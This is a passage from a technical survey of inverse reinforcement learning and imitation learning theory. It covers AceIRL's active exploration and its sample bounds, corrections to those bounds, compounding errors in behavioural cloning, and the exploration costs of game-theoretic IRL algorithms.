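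The full version of AceIRL predicts this effect. For any candidate exploration policy, it uses the estimated transitions to calculate how often the policy will visit each state and action during the batch. It adds these expected visits to the existing counts and computes the widths that would result. It can then search for the policy that would leave the least uncertainty after the batch, rather than one that seeks out the states and actions that are most uncertain now.

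The full version also uses the expert's advice to guide exploration, by ruling out policies that are clearly bad. After each batch, an ordinary IRL algorithm picks one reward from the estimated feasible set. Lindner and colleagues use maximum entropy IRL in their experiments, but the method allows others. AceIRL keeps a policy as plausibly optimal if its estimated value under this reward is within 10ε_k of the best, where ε_k is the current error bound. Initially ε_k is H/10, so every policy qualifies. As the bound shrinks, fewer policies qualify, and AceIRL ignores uncertainty that only discarded policies would encounter. The stopping rule is the same as before, except that its error bound covers only plausible policies.

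The exploration policy must now minimise a maximum taken over plausible policies. Lindner and colleagues turn this into a convex optimisation problem, which standard software can solve. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The total width that a plausible policy meets is linear in these frequencies, so the inner maximisation is a linear program. Replacing it with its dual, an equivalent minimisation, leaves a single minimisation. The solution is a set of frequencies, and dividing each action's frequency by the total for its state gives the exploration policy. Solving this problem for every batch adds computation, and they aim to remove this step in future work.

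### What a large gap could save

For the full version, Lindner and colleagues state a bound equal to the smaller of two quantities. One is H⁵SA/ε², as for the greedy version. The other is

H⁴SA · ε_last² / (g²ε²).

Here ε_last is the error bound at the start of the last batch. The advantage gap g is how far the second-best action falls short of the best one in the state and step where the two are closest. The gap is measured under the true feasible reward closest to the one the IRL algorithm picked.

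If batches are small, ε_last is only slightly larger than ε, so the two nearly cancel, leaving about H⁴SA/g², which does not depend on the required accuracy. Intuitively, once the learner knows the environment well enough to tell the best action from the others everywhere, more precision does not change its policy. With H = 20, a gap of 0.5 and ε = 0.01, this would be 50,000 times smaller than the general bound. A large batch can undo most of this improvement. In the same example, if the error bound were 1 before the last batch and fell to 0.01 during it, the improvement would be only a factor of five.

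The theorem as printed does not establish this saving. Its formula takes the minimum of the squared advantage over all actions, including the best one, whose advantage is zero. This makes the gap-dependent quantity infinite, so the theorem reduces to the general bound. The obvious repair is to take the minimum over only the other actions, which fits the explanation that Lindner and colleagues give. But their proof also requires the width of every action to fall below a multiple of its advantage. The best action never meets this condition, because its advantage is zero and its width is always positive. A gap-dependent bound may well hold for AceIRL, but proving it would need a different argument for the best actions.

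Even a repaired version would depend on which reward the IRL algorithm selects, a problem that Metelli and colleagues point out in such analyses generally. The expert's action may be much better than the others under one reward in the feasible set, but all actions are equally good under the zero reward, which is also in the set.

### Experiments on small environments

Lindner and colleagues tested the algorithm in five simulated environments with an expert that never randomises. They counted the steps until the learner's policy had a normalised regret below 0.4, meaning that its loss was less than 40 per cent of the difference between the best and worst possible policies. The table gives averages over 50 random seeds.

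| Environment | Episodes per batch | Random exploration | AceIRL Greedy | Full AceIRL | Uniform sampling, generative model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Paths | 50 | 17,840 | 24,180 | 10,780 | 1,900 |
| Four Paths | 100 | 17,840 | 32,760 | 14,080 | 1,900 |
| Four Paths | 200 | 17,840 | 52,000 | 16,160 | 1,900 |
| Double Chain | 50 | 23,640 | 16,240 | 11,580 | 1,980 |
| Double Chain | 100 | 23,640 | 22,200 | 15,440 | 1,980 |
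| Double Chain | 200 | 23,640 | 37,200 | 20,400 | 1,980 |
| Random environments | 1 | 22 | 23 | 21 | 22 |
| Chain | 1 | 161 | 153 | 142 | 78 |
| Gridworld | 1 | 45 | 46 | 48 | 43 |

Four Paths has a start state and four paths of ten states each. Every move fails with a probability between 0 and 0.3 that depends on the direction, and a failed move takes the agent the opposite way. One path, chosen at random, has a reward of 1 at its end. Double Chain is a line of 31 states, with the start in the middle and the reward at one end. In both environments the interesting states are far from the start, and planned exploration helps. With 50 episodes per batch, full AceIRL needs about 40 per cent fewer steps than random exploration in Four Paths and about 50 per cent fewer in Double Chain.

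AceIRL's advantage over random exploration depends on frequent updates. In Four Paths, with 200 episodes per batch, the difference between the two is smaller than the standard error of either average. Greedy exploration is worse than random exploration at every batch size in Four Paths, because it uses a whole batch to explore whatever looked most uncertain at the start.

The small environments provide little evidence about how the strategies compare. In the random ones, 22 steps are only about two ten-step episodes, so almost any strategy passes the test before it can plan. The gridworld has only nine cells, and the three exploration strategies perform about equally well there. AceIRL's lead in Chain is less than two standard errors.

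Exploring without a generative model also takes more samples in practice, although the bounds have the same order. In Four Paths, full AceIRL needs nearly six times as many steps as uniform sampling with a generative model, because it has to move through the environment to reach each state it samples.

These runs are all far too short for the guarantee to apply. The 10,780 steps correspond to 539 episodes, and an entry needs about 200 visits before its width falls below the maximum. At most 53 of the 3,280 entries could have reached that point, so the stopping rule would be far from satisfied. With the constant from the proof, the bound is 128H⁴SA/ε² episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is 3.4 billion for ε = 1 in Four Paths. If the experiments used the widths as printed, every policy would still have counted as plausibly optimal, and the improvement over greedy exploration would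 have come entirely from better planning of the batches.

The step counts also overstate how much the expert has to do. In Four Paths, an expert that never randomises has at most 820 different answers to give, one for each state and step, so a learner that remembered them would need to ask at most 820 times instead of 10,780.

### Missing terms in the bound

AceIRL's accuracy requirement covers every feasible reward, but its proof applies Hoeffding's inequality as if the learner had fixed one value function V in advance. The same difference, between one reward and every feasible reward, added a factor of S to the lower bound for a generative model. Zhao and colleagues correct the leading term of AceIRL's bound to H⁴S²A/ε² episodes, or H⁵S²A/ε² steps. For Four Paths, the correction multiplies the bound by 41. Metelli and colleagues read the original result more narrowly, as a guarantee for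 one reference reward in each set, which doesn't require the extra factor of S.

Zhao and colleagues also restore a missing term for experts that randomise. If an expert plays an action one time in a hundred and the learner never sees it, the published analysis counts only a hundredth of the action's shortfall as error. But the feasible set depends on whether the expert ever plays the action, so the reward inferred for that action can be wrong by the whole shortfall. The missing term is of order H²SA/(π_min ε) episodes, where π_min is the smallest probability with which the expert plays any of its actions. It grows only as 1/ε, so it matters most when the required accuracy is low or some of the expert's actions are very rare.

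Metelli and colleagues add that AceIRL may recover rewards outside the allowed range, because its error analysis lacks the rescaling they later introduced. Adding the rescaling would not affect AceIRL's accuracy measure, since it leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

### Perfect scores for a wrong environment

The accuracy measure has a more serious weakness. Zhao and colleagues prove that the error is zero whenever the learner knows the expert's policy, no matter how wrong its estimate of the environment is.

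The proof uses the explicit form of the feasible rewards. Any choice of shortfalls A_h and values V_h generates one reward with the true transitions and another with the estimated ones. In each environment, a policy is optimal for the corresponding reward if and only if it never plays an action with a positive shortfall that the expert avoids. This condition doesn't depend on the transitions, so the two rewards have the same optimal policies. A policy that the learner computes from the second reward and the estimated transitions is therefore also optimal for the first reward under the true transitions, and the measured loss is zero.

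In the two-room house, let the true reward be 1 for the upper room, −1 for the lower room and 0 for the first move. Going right is then worth 0.2 more than going left. Suppose the learner believes that right leads upstairs with probability 0.9, when the true probability is 0.6. The same shortfall and values now generate a reward of −0.6 for going right, with the other entries unchanged. In the house the learner imagines, going right is worth −0.6 + 0.8 = 0.2 and going left is worth 0, so the learner correctly goes right, because the error in the reward cancels the error in the probability.

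They stop cancelling when the recovered reward is used with the correct transition probabilities. In the real house, going right is worth −0.6 + 0.2 = −0.4 under this reward, so left becomes the better choice. The reward is therefore not feasible in the real house, yet it is perfectly accurate under AceIRL's measure. This undermines one of the main reasons for inferring a reward, which is to use it after the learner's knowledge of the environment has changed or improved.

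Zhao and colleagues illustrate their result with a more extreme pair of environments. Every action leads to state 1 in the true environment and to state 2 in the estimated one. AceIRL's measure gives a distance of 0, while theirs, which compares the values of rewards generated from the same A_h and V_h, gives at least 1. The example is weaker than the theorem behind it, because the two feasible sets are identical, whereas those in the two-room house differ. No action affects the next state in either environment, so a reward is feasible in both under the same condition, that the expert's action has the highest immediate reward. The same A_h and V_h can still generate different members of that set in the two environments, which is the only difference Zhao and colleagues' measure picks up here.

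This weakness also makes the accuracy requirement much easier to meet than the amount of exploration in the H⁵ bound suggests. With a generative model and an expert that never randomises, HS queries reveal the whole expert policy. By the theorem of Zhao and colleagues, a learner could then make up any transition probabilities and still meet the requirement exactly, so the number of queries does not depend on ε.

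AceIRL does not exploit this loophole. The greedy version keeps exploring until its widths are small along every policy's route. If those widths include the missing factor of S, so that they bound the transition errors, the learner can evaluate any reward accurately in the real environment. Its data can therefore support a stronger guarantee than the one Lindner and colleagues state. Zhao and colleagues obtain such a guarantee with their algorithm, RLE, which also relies on reward-free exploration.

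### Newer choices of what to ask

In the more recent *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the expert produces the whole trajectory instead of commenting on one that the learner made. This avoids asking people what they would do in situations they would never have got into, but the learner no longer chooses every state where it receives an answer.

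The same paper drops the assumption that the expert always acts optimally. According to the paper, all earlier theory on how many samples IRL needs made this assumption, under which observing the expert once in each state is enough to determine the optimal policy. The paper instead uses a Boltzmann model, in which the expert chooses better actions more often but sometimes chooses worse ones. A single answer is then weak evidence, so it can be worth asking the expert about the same state again. Earlier Bayesian methods also chose their questions actively, but Lindner and colleagues note that those methods had no theoretical guarantees.

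The learner can also choose the environment in which the expert acts. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) propose this in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and their approach needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods they compared it with.

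## How many demonstrations a near-expert policy needs

When the goal is a near-expert policy rather than the reward itself, the expert's time is often the scarce resource. Let N be the number of expert demonstrations, each an episode of H steps, and let ε be the expert's total value minus the learner's. Each step's reward is between 0 and 1, so an episode's total reward is at most H.

### Matching the expert's features

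Abbeel and Ng assume that the unknown reward is a weighted sum of k known features of the state. For a driver, the features might record whether the car has just hit another one or is in the middle lane. Each feature lies between 0 and 1, and the absolute values of the weights w add up to at most 1. Their model uses a discount factor γ, so 1/(1 − γ) again plays the part of H. The expected discounted totals of the features under a policy π form a vector μ(π) with k entries, and the policy's value is w·μ(π). If this vector is within ε of the expert's, then

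|w·μ(π) − w·μ(π^E)| ≤ ‖w‖₂ · ‖μ(π) − μ(π^E)‖₂ ≤ ε.

The first step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The second holds because the Euclidean length ‖w‖₂ never exceeds the sum of the absolute weights. The argument uses no other property of w, so the policy is nearly as good as the expert under every reward of this form.

The demonstrations therefore only have to supply k averages. Each total lies between 0 and H, and Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of demonstrations that puts every average within ε/(2√k) of the truth, and the whole vector within ε/2:

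N = 2kH² ln(2k/δ)/ε².

The learner searches for a matching policy in rounds. In each round, it finds the weights under which the expert beats all the collected policies by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the collection. When the margin falls to ε, some mixture of the collected policies matches the expert. This takes on the order of (kH²/ε²) log(kH/ε) rounds, each of which requires solving an RL problem.

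*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) treats the task as a game between a learner who picks policies and an opponent who picks rewards. The number of rounds its algorithm needs grows with ln k rather than k ln k. The analysis also removes the factor k from the number of demonstrations. Because the absolute values of the reward weights sum to at most 1, the error in value can't exceed the largest error in any single feature. If the learner solves every inner problem exactly, 18H² ln(2k/δ)/ε² sufficiently long demonstrations are enough. Syed and Schapire believe that the argument about demonstrations applies to the older algorithm too.

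One of Abbeel and Ng's test environments had 64 features and γ = 0.99, which corresponds to H = 100. For ε = 10 and δ = 0.01, their formula gives about 121,000 demonstrations. Syed and Schapire's newer formula gives about 17,000, along with about 17,000 rounds of planning. Their learner can also outperform the expert. They assume the user knows which features are good and which are bad, so the learner can prefer a policy that does better than the expert on every feature, if one exists.

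Both methods use the states in a demonstration and ignore the actions, which makes learning harder. *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) proves that a learner that sees only state features needs on the order of H²/ε² expert samples, however much it interacts with the environment. Without any interaction, it can't learn the task.

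### One mistake and the rest of the episode

A learner that also sees the expert's actions can copy them, as in behavioural cloning. But its training data come only from states the expert visits, so one wrong action can take it to a state where it has no expert action to copy, and it may receive no reward for the rest of the episode.

Suppose the learner makes an error with probability q at each step and earns nothing from its first error onwards. The first error comes at step h with probability q(1 − q)^(h−1) and loses the learner H − h + 1 in reward, so the expected loss is about qH²/2 as long as qH is small. With q = 0.001, the loss is 4.9 for H = 100 and 18.8 for H = 200. This roughly quadratic growth of the loss with H is known as compounding errors.

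Ross and Bagnell gave an example of it in 2010, but cloning solves that example perfectly after one demonstration, as Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*. They study tabular environments, where the right action may be different in each of the S states at each of the H steps. If the expert never randomises, the expected loss of cloning from N demonstrations is at most on the order of SH²/N. No learner can improve on this order in the worst case without knowing the transition probabilities.

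The upper bound comes from the probability that the expert reaches a state missing from the demonstrations. A state that the expert visits with probability p at a given step is missing at that step from all N demonstrations with probability (1 − p)^N. The product p(1 − p)^N is at most 1/(eN), so summing over the S states shows that the expert is in an unseen state with probability at most S/(eN) at each step. Multiplying this by the maximum remaining reward and adding over the H steps gives a loss of at most SH(H + 1)/(2eN).

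The lower bound comes from a problem in which the expert's action always leads to a randomly drawn state and any other action leads to a dead end without reward. Most states have a probability of only about 1/N at each step, so more than a third of them will be missing from the demonstrations for any given step. A learner that reaches one of these missing states has to guess the expert's action.

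### What interaction saves

A learner that consults the expert during learning still has this problem. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that the same lower bound holds when the learner plays N episodes itself and asks the expert what to do in every state it reaches, because it still misses too many rare states. The result depends on counting whole episodes. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) instead counts each state the expert is asked about, and proves that a learner who asks about one state at a time can beat cloning when mistakes are easy to recover from.

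Knowing the transition probabilities helps more. In the environment with the dead end, a learner that knows them can work out which action leads back to familiar states. Rajaraman and colleagues' algorithm, MIMIC-MD, splits the demonstrations in half. It copies the expert in states that appear in the first half. In other states, it chooses a policy whose visits match those in the second half, counting only episodes that have already left the states seen in the first half.

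Those episodes are at most about a fraction SH/N of the total, so the learner has little left to estimate. The sampling error for a state with frequency p is about √(p/N). Over S states whose frequencies add up to SH/N, the errors total at most S√H/N per step, or SH^(3/2)/N over H steps. If the learner matched all visits, including those where it could copy the expert, the frequencies would add up to 1 and the total would be H√(S/N). MIMIC-MD achieves the smaller of the two. Rajaraman and colleagues' lower bound for known transitions is SH/N, which leaves a factor-of-√H gap.

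*Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* (Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2022) explains why the learner has to both copy the expert's actions and match its state visits. Suppose the expert's action leads to a good or a bad state with equal probability, and the agent then stays there. If 55 of 100 demonstrations happen to end in the bad state, a learner that matches visits will sometimes choose a worse action to reproduce the 55 per cent. This lowers the policy's value by about 5 when H = 100. Cloning avoids this error but fails in environments with many unseen states, where matching would lead the learner back to familiar ones.

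Swamy and colleagues' method, replay estimation, runs the cloned policy repeatedly in a simulator and keeps the parts of each run where the learner is confident of the expert's action. Averaging over these runs reduces the effect of random variation in the demonstrations. The learner estimates the expert's other visits directly from the demonstrations, then matches the combined estimate. The loss again grows as the smaller of H^(3/2)/N and H/√N, which they describe as optimal. The method also works with linear features in place of a table. It needs no more of the expert's time, but the number of demonstrations doesn't include the computation used by the simulator.

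### When the horizon drops out

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, challenged the view that cloning must suffer from long horizons. Their learner chooses, from a class Π of candidate policies, the one that gives the expert's recorded actions the highest probability. This is cloning with the logarithmic loss, already the usual choice in practice. If the expert never randomises and Π contains the expert's policy, then with probability at least 1 − δ the loss is at most

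8R log(2|Π|/δ)/N,

where |Π| is the number of policies in the class and R is the largest total reward an episode can bring. The horizon does not appear.

The proof bounds the probability that the learner and the expert disagree anywhere in an episode. Until their first disagreement they visit the same states with the same probabilities, so the chance of a disagreement is the same whichever of them is acting. This removes the usual added error from training on the expert's states and then acting in the learner's own. A disagreement lowers the episode's reward by at most R, and standard results on maximum likelihood limit its probability to the order of log(|Π|/δ)/N.

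The loss can still depend on the horizon H through R or Π. If the reward at each step can be as high as 1, then R = H and the loss grows linearly with H. If the policy can also differ from step to step, a tabular class has A^(SH) members, so log|Π| is SH ln A and the loss is again of order H², in agreement with Rajaraman and colleagues. If the policy is the same at every step, the class has only A^S members and the loss stays linear in H. Foster and colleagues note that virtually all practical work shares parameters across steps.

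Consulting the expert still helps a learner that uses a separate rule for each step. If one wrong action lowers the total reward by at most μ when the expert takes over afterwards, μ replaces R in the bound for DAgger, a standard algorithm that queries the expert on the learner's own episodes.

With shared rules and a reward at every step, even knowing the environment exactly does not remove the remaining factor of H. Suppose one episode in N starts in a rare state and stays there, and each correct action earns 1. With probability about 0.37, no demonstration includes that state. The learner then has to guess the right action, because the transition probabilities contain no information about which one it is. A wrong guess loses H in one episode out of N, for an average loss of H/N.

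Imitating an expert that randomises takes more data. Foster and colleagues prove that the loss can then be of order H/√N, even with only two candidate policies. Rajaraman and colleagues had found an expected loss of order SH² log(N)/N for such experts. The two results are compatible because gains and losses relative to the expert can cancel in expectation. Suppose the expert tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0. If a learner copies the observed frequencies, its average reward will typically differ from the expert's by about 1/(2√N), and is equally likely to be higher or lower. The expected loss is therefore zero, but a single learner can still lose about 1/(2√N).

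Foster and colleagues tested the theory under conditions that favor it, and their results agreed with it. They scaled rewards so that the expert averaged at most 1, and gave the imitator the expert's network architecture. As the horizon grew, the loss stayed flat or fell slightly for a simulated walker and an Atari game. It rose in a task of closing brackets in the right order, where longer strings also require a more complex policy.

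### Whether inferring a reward saves demonstrations

The table assumes S = 100, A = 10, H = 100 and an expert that never randomises. It leaves out constants and all logarithms except ln A.

| Method or limit | Formula | ε = 10 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, separate rule for each step | SH²/ε | 100,000 | 10 million |
| Matching all visits, transitions known | SH²/ε² | 10,000 | 100 million |
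| MIMIC-MD, transitions known | smaller of SH^(3/2)/ε and SH²/ε² | 10,000 | 1 million |
| Lower bound, transitions known | SH/ε | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Log-loss cloning, one rule for all steps | SH ln(A)/ε | 2,300 | 230,000 |

Maximum entropy IRL and many other IRL algorithms match visits or features, so the second row is the closest to ordinary practice. That method needs fewer demonstrations than the first row's when a loss of 10 is acceptable, but ten times as many when the loss must stay below 0.1. MIMIC-MD needs fewer demonstrations at both accuracies. The method in the last row needs even fewer and doesn't need access to the environment, but only because it assumes that the expert follows one rule throughout.

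Constant factors can hide these differences. The counting argument for cloning with separate rules gives about 18,600 demonstrations at ε = 10, and Foster and colleagues' formula gives about 18,800 at δ = 0.01, so assuming a single rule doesn't provably save any demonstrations at this horizon. At H = 1,000, the counting argument gives 1.8 million and the formula gives 188,000.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) gives another reason to doubt that the reward itself reduces the number of demonstrations needed. The paper compares two ways of fitting an entropy-regularised model, in which each reward determines exactly one policy. The first finds the reward under which the expert is closest to optimal. The second clones the expert but considers only policies that some reward in the class would produce. The two methods give the same answer with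 unlimited data, or with any set of demonstrations if transitions are deterministic. With finite data and random transitions, their objectives differ by a term that reflects chance in the observed transitions.

On this account, a set of candidate rewards is one way to specify a set of candidate policies. Using rewards reduces the number of demonstrations needed if they describe the expert more compactly than a direct list of policies would. It can also make the computation easier, because searching over linear rewards is a convex problem, while cloning over the same policies is generally not convex when transitions are random.

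### When no candidate policy matches the expert

Foster and colleagues' main guarantee requires the policy class to contain the expert's policy. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) gives examples where it does not. A self-driving car may be unable to recognise the hand gestures that a human driver responds to, and a robot's body may not allow it to repeat a human movement. Even rounding continuous actions to a fixed list can leave an error that no number of demonstrations removes, according to *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026).

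Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, show that the error then depends on the horizon again. They compare the probabilities of whole episodes using the squared Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 2. Let m be this distance between the expert and the closest policy in the class. Even with unlimited demonstrations, log-loss cloning can produce a policy whose distance from the expert is of order Hm. The loss in value grows with the square root of the distance. For m = 0.0001 and H = 100, ignoring constants, the closest policy would lose about 1 per cent of R and the cloned policy about 10 per cent.

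The demonstrations contain enough information to avoid this. Rohatgi and colleagues adapt an existing statistical method, the ρ-estimator, which compares each candidate policy with every other and limits how much any one demonstration can influence the result. It reaches a distance of order m + log(|Π|/δ)/N without interaction, but the search it requires is impractical for large policy classes. They also prove that any method that sums a separate loss for each step must have a factor of order H. Their proof uses a very small mismatch, m = 2^(−H), so the result may not apply to larger ones.

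The factor also depends on how one measures the mismatch. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) cites a result from the same year in which the log loss has only a constant factor if one measures the mismatch by KL divergence. But the KL divergence can be infinite when the best candidate never takes some action that the expert takes.

Another response is to make assumptions about the environment instead of the expert. *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (2025) assumes that the Q-function of every policy is linear in known features. Its algorithms can then come arbitrarily close to the expert's performance using offline data, even if the expert's policy is too complex to belong to any manageable policy class.

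Espinosa-Dice and colleagues argue that a learner that must make some mistakes has to interact with the environment to find out which ones lose a lot of reward. Their claim that all offline algorithms suffer from compounding errors in this setting is too broad, because the ρ-estimator is offline and avoids the extra factor. But their argument holds when whole episodes are the wrong unit for comparing the learner with the expert. Suppose the best available policy errs on 1 per cent of steps and no error has lasting effects. Over 100 steps, it departs from the expert in 63 per cent of episodes, so a guarantee based on whole episodes allows the learner to lose most of the reward.

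Their algorithm STILE instead compares how often each policy visits each state and takes each action. In this example those frequencies differ by about 0.02 in total, and the corresponding term in STILE's bound is 3 × 100 × 0.02 = 6, out of a possible 100. STILE requires the transition probabilities and a comparison of every pair of candidates, which is infeasible for neural networks. A practical alternative, GUITAR, restarts the learner from states in the demonstrations or in other offline data. Its error from the mismatch grows linearly with H if, for any reward, the policy class can always come within a constant of the best one-step improvement.

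## Why solving imitation as a game inherits the cost of exploration

The number of demonstrations doesn't measure how much work a learner must do to turn them into a policy. In the earlier example with 64 features, Syed and Schapire's algorithm plans about 17,000 times, once for each new candidate reward. Planning takes little computation in a small environment with known transition probabilities. If those probabilities are unknown, each planning step becomes a reinforcement learning problem that may require exploration, and in the worst case the number of episodes grows exponentially with the horizon.

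### A policy against a reward

Let J(π, f) be the expected total reward of policy π over an episode when the reward function is f, and let F be a class of candidate rewards. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, treat imitation as the zero-sum game

min over π, max over f in F, of J(π^E, f) − J(π, f).

The learner picks a policy, and an opponent picks the reward in F under which the expert beats that policy by the widest margin. If the true reward belongs to F, the learner's loss relative to the expert is at most this margin, so a small margin guarantees a near-expert policy.

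Most algorithms play this game over many rounds. In *Of Moments and Matching* (2021), Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues divide them into dual and primal algorithms. In a dual algorithm, the opponent follows a no-regret strategy, so that over many rounds its average score approaches that of the best fixed reward. The learner plays a best response, which is a policy that is optimal for the current reward. In a primal algorithm, the learner follows the no-regret strategy and the opponent plays the best response. Maximum entropy IRL is dual, as is Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a classifier to tell the learner's behaviour from the expert's, is primal. Syed and Schapire's algorithm adjusts the reward weights gradually and computes a near-optimal policy for each set of weights, so it is dual by the 2023 paper's definition, although that paper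 labels it primal.

The proof that a dual algorithm works is short. Let f_n and π_n be the reward and policy in round n, out of N rounds. The opponent's regret is the amount by which its total score falls short of the best fixed reward's. By the definition of regret, every reward f in F satisfies

(1/N) Σ [J(π^E, f) − J(π_n, f)] ≤ (1/N) Σ [J(π^E, f_n) − J(π_n, f_n)] + regret/N.

No term in the sum on the right is positive, because π_n is optimal for f_n and so the expert does no better than π_n under f_n. The left side is the loss under f of a learner that picks one of the N policies at random before each episode and follows it to the end. This loss is therefore at most regret/N, which shrinks towards zero as N grows.

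Each best response in this scheme requires solving a full RL problem. A primal algorithm, as usually written, also has to solve a full RL problem. Follow the regularised leader, a standard no-regret rule, selects the policy that does best against the average of all rewards so far, with a bonus for randomness. Finding that policy is an ordinary RL problem that uses the average reward instead of the latest one.

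### One rewarded leaf among many

Swamy and colleagues prove that both versions can need on the order of A^H interactions with the environment before their loss falls below half of the best possible value. Their example is a tree in which every action leads to its own new state, so an episode of H decisions ends at one of A^H leaves. Each candidate reward is 1 at a single leaf and 0 elsewhere. The expert always goes left, and the true reward is at the leftmost leaf.

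In the dual version, the learner has to maximise a candidate reward it is given. An episode that ends at the wrong leaf returns zero and rules out only that leaf. With A = 10 and H = 20, there are 10²⁰ leaves. A learner that tries a new leaf in every episode needs 5 × 10¹⁹ episodes for an even chance of finding the right one, which would take about 1.6 million years at a million episodes per second.

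In the primal version, the average reward may be spread over several leaves, one for each distinct choice the opponent has made. This makes it easier to find some reward but not to find the best leaf. Suppose after ten rounds one leaf is worth 0.6 and four others are worth 0.1 each. A learner that finds one of the four cannot tell from its own episodes whether a better leaf exists, so it has to keep searching. It again needs on the order of A^H interactions.

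In each round, GAIL takes only a small step towards a better policy instead of solving a complete RL problem. According to *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the difficulty of exploration remains. In the tree, a policy that initially chooses at random reaches the rewarded leaf once in 10²⁰ episodes. Almost every batch of episodes contains no reward, so the learner cannot tell which direction to step in.

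### What the learner already knows

The theorem is about the horizon, but the tree also has about 1.1 × 10²⁰ states. The learner has to visit on the order of S states, where S is the total number in the tree, so the requirement grows only linearly with S. A tree with ten actions and 1,111 states is only three decisions deep. The theorem is therefore consistent with guarantees that are polynomial in S, such as the one in *Online Apprenticeship Learning* (2021), where the total error from exploration over K episodes is of order √(H⁴S²AK).

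This expert is also easy to imitate. A single demonstration shows all 20 states on the path and the action to take in each, so behavioural cloning solves the problem without interacting with the environment. The lower bound applies when the inner solver starts every episode at the root, learns about rewards only by reaching them, and ignores the demonstrations.

This template wastes a lot of information. In the tree, the expert can outscore the learner only when the reward is at the leftmost leaf, so an opponent that plays a best response will choose that reward as soon as the learner goes elsewhere. The algorithm then has both the location of the reward and a recording of the route to it, but its inner solver searches for the route without using either.

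The result also depends on how sparse the candidate rewards are. Suppose F contained every reward with entries between −1 and 1. The opponent could then reward each step along the part of the expert's path that the learner had missed. A learner that tried each of the ten actions at each of the 20 levels, and kept the one that was rewarded, would find the whole path within 200 episodes.

The learner chose the candidate rewards itself, so even when they are sparse it can look up their values instead of discovering them by trial and error. It does not know the dynamics, meaning which actions lead to which states, but a single round of reward-free exploration can supply that knowledge for every candidate. The proof by Swamy and colleagues describes a new RL problem in every round, but their bound of order A^H is not multiplied by the number of rounds. In the tree, even one exploration is infeasible,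 because a full map takes about 10²⁰ episodes. In an environment of moderate size, exploring once instead of in each of 17,000 rounds could determine whether the method is practical.

In 2007, Syed and Schapire had sketched a way to avoid exploration altogether. Their learner estimates the transitions from the demonstrations, but only for the states and actions that the expert visits often. It treats everything else as leading to a "dead state", and then plans in this pessimistic model. For the tree, the model would contain little besides the path to the left. This approach takes more of the expert's time, because the number of demonstrations in their sketch grows with S³A/ε³.

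### Doing as well as the expert is enough

The proof for dual algorithms does not require π_n to be a best response, because it uses the optimality of π_n only to conclude that the expert does not beat π_n under f_n. If the expert beats each π_n by at most ε under f_n, the same argument gives a final loss of at most ε + regret/N. Swamy and colleagues call such a policy a relative best response. *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* relaxes the condition further, requiring the policies to compete with the expert only on average over the rounds, because the bound depends only on that average.

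This makes a large difference when the expert is far from optimal under a candidate reward. Suppose a candidate gives a reward of 0.3 at the leftmost leaf and 1 at another leaf somewhere in the tree. A best response has to find the other leaf, but a relative best response can go left and collect 0.3, because the expert gets no more than that. Going left is a relative best response to every possible reward in this tree. Swamy and colleagues report that an earlier draft of their paper missed this and wrongly concluded that dual algorithms could not use the expert's states to reduce exploration.

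*The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) describes the same waste in a binary tree where the candidate reward is 1 at the expert's leaf and at a spurious one. The learner searches the whole tree, although matching the expert only requires it to compete with policies that visit states similar to the expert's.

One remedy, which GUITAR also uses, is to restart the learner from states in the demonstrations. The simplest algorithm of Swamy and colleagues works backwards from the last step. For each step, it places the learner in a state that the expert visited at that step, tries a random action, follows the policies it has already chosen for the later steps, and uses the results to choose a policy for the current one. Each of the H rounds takes at most on the order of H³A² log(|Π||F|/δ)/ε² interactions, where |Π| and |F| are the numbers of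 candidate policies and rewards and ε is the error per step, averaged over the horizon. In the tree, with 10²⁰ of each, δ = 0.01 and a loss of at most 0.5, the total is about 10¹⁵ steps, ignoring constants, which is still huge but grows polynomially with H. However, errors can compound, so the loss can reach εH², whereas an approximate solution of the original game loses only on the order of εH. In experiments, learners that used restarts found strong policies faster than standard IRL on four of five simulated tasks. Mixing restarts with ordinary episodes worked better than restarts alone in the three locomotion tasks and worse in the two mazes.

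Restarts require a simulator or another environment that can return to any state on demand. Wu and colleagues give the example of a robot learning a backflip, which nobody can place in mid-air halfway through the flip. They instead solve the inner problem with algorithms designed for offline data, which assign low values to actions that the data do not contain. In the tree, the demonstrations never include a step to the right, so the learner expects little from going right and does not explore there. Wu and colleagues also tested a simpler change, adding the demonstrations to the stored experience that an ordinary RL algorithm learns from. In four simulated robot tasks, this learner reached 90 per cent of the expert's performance after 140 to 299 rounds of 5,000 steps. Without the demonstrations, it took 331 rounds instead of 299 in one task and had not reached that level after 200 to 438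 rounds in the other three. But the simpler change does not help in the worst case, because an ordinary algorithm may still try every path to confirm that it is worthless.

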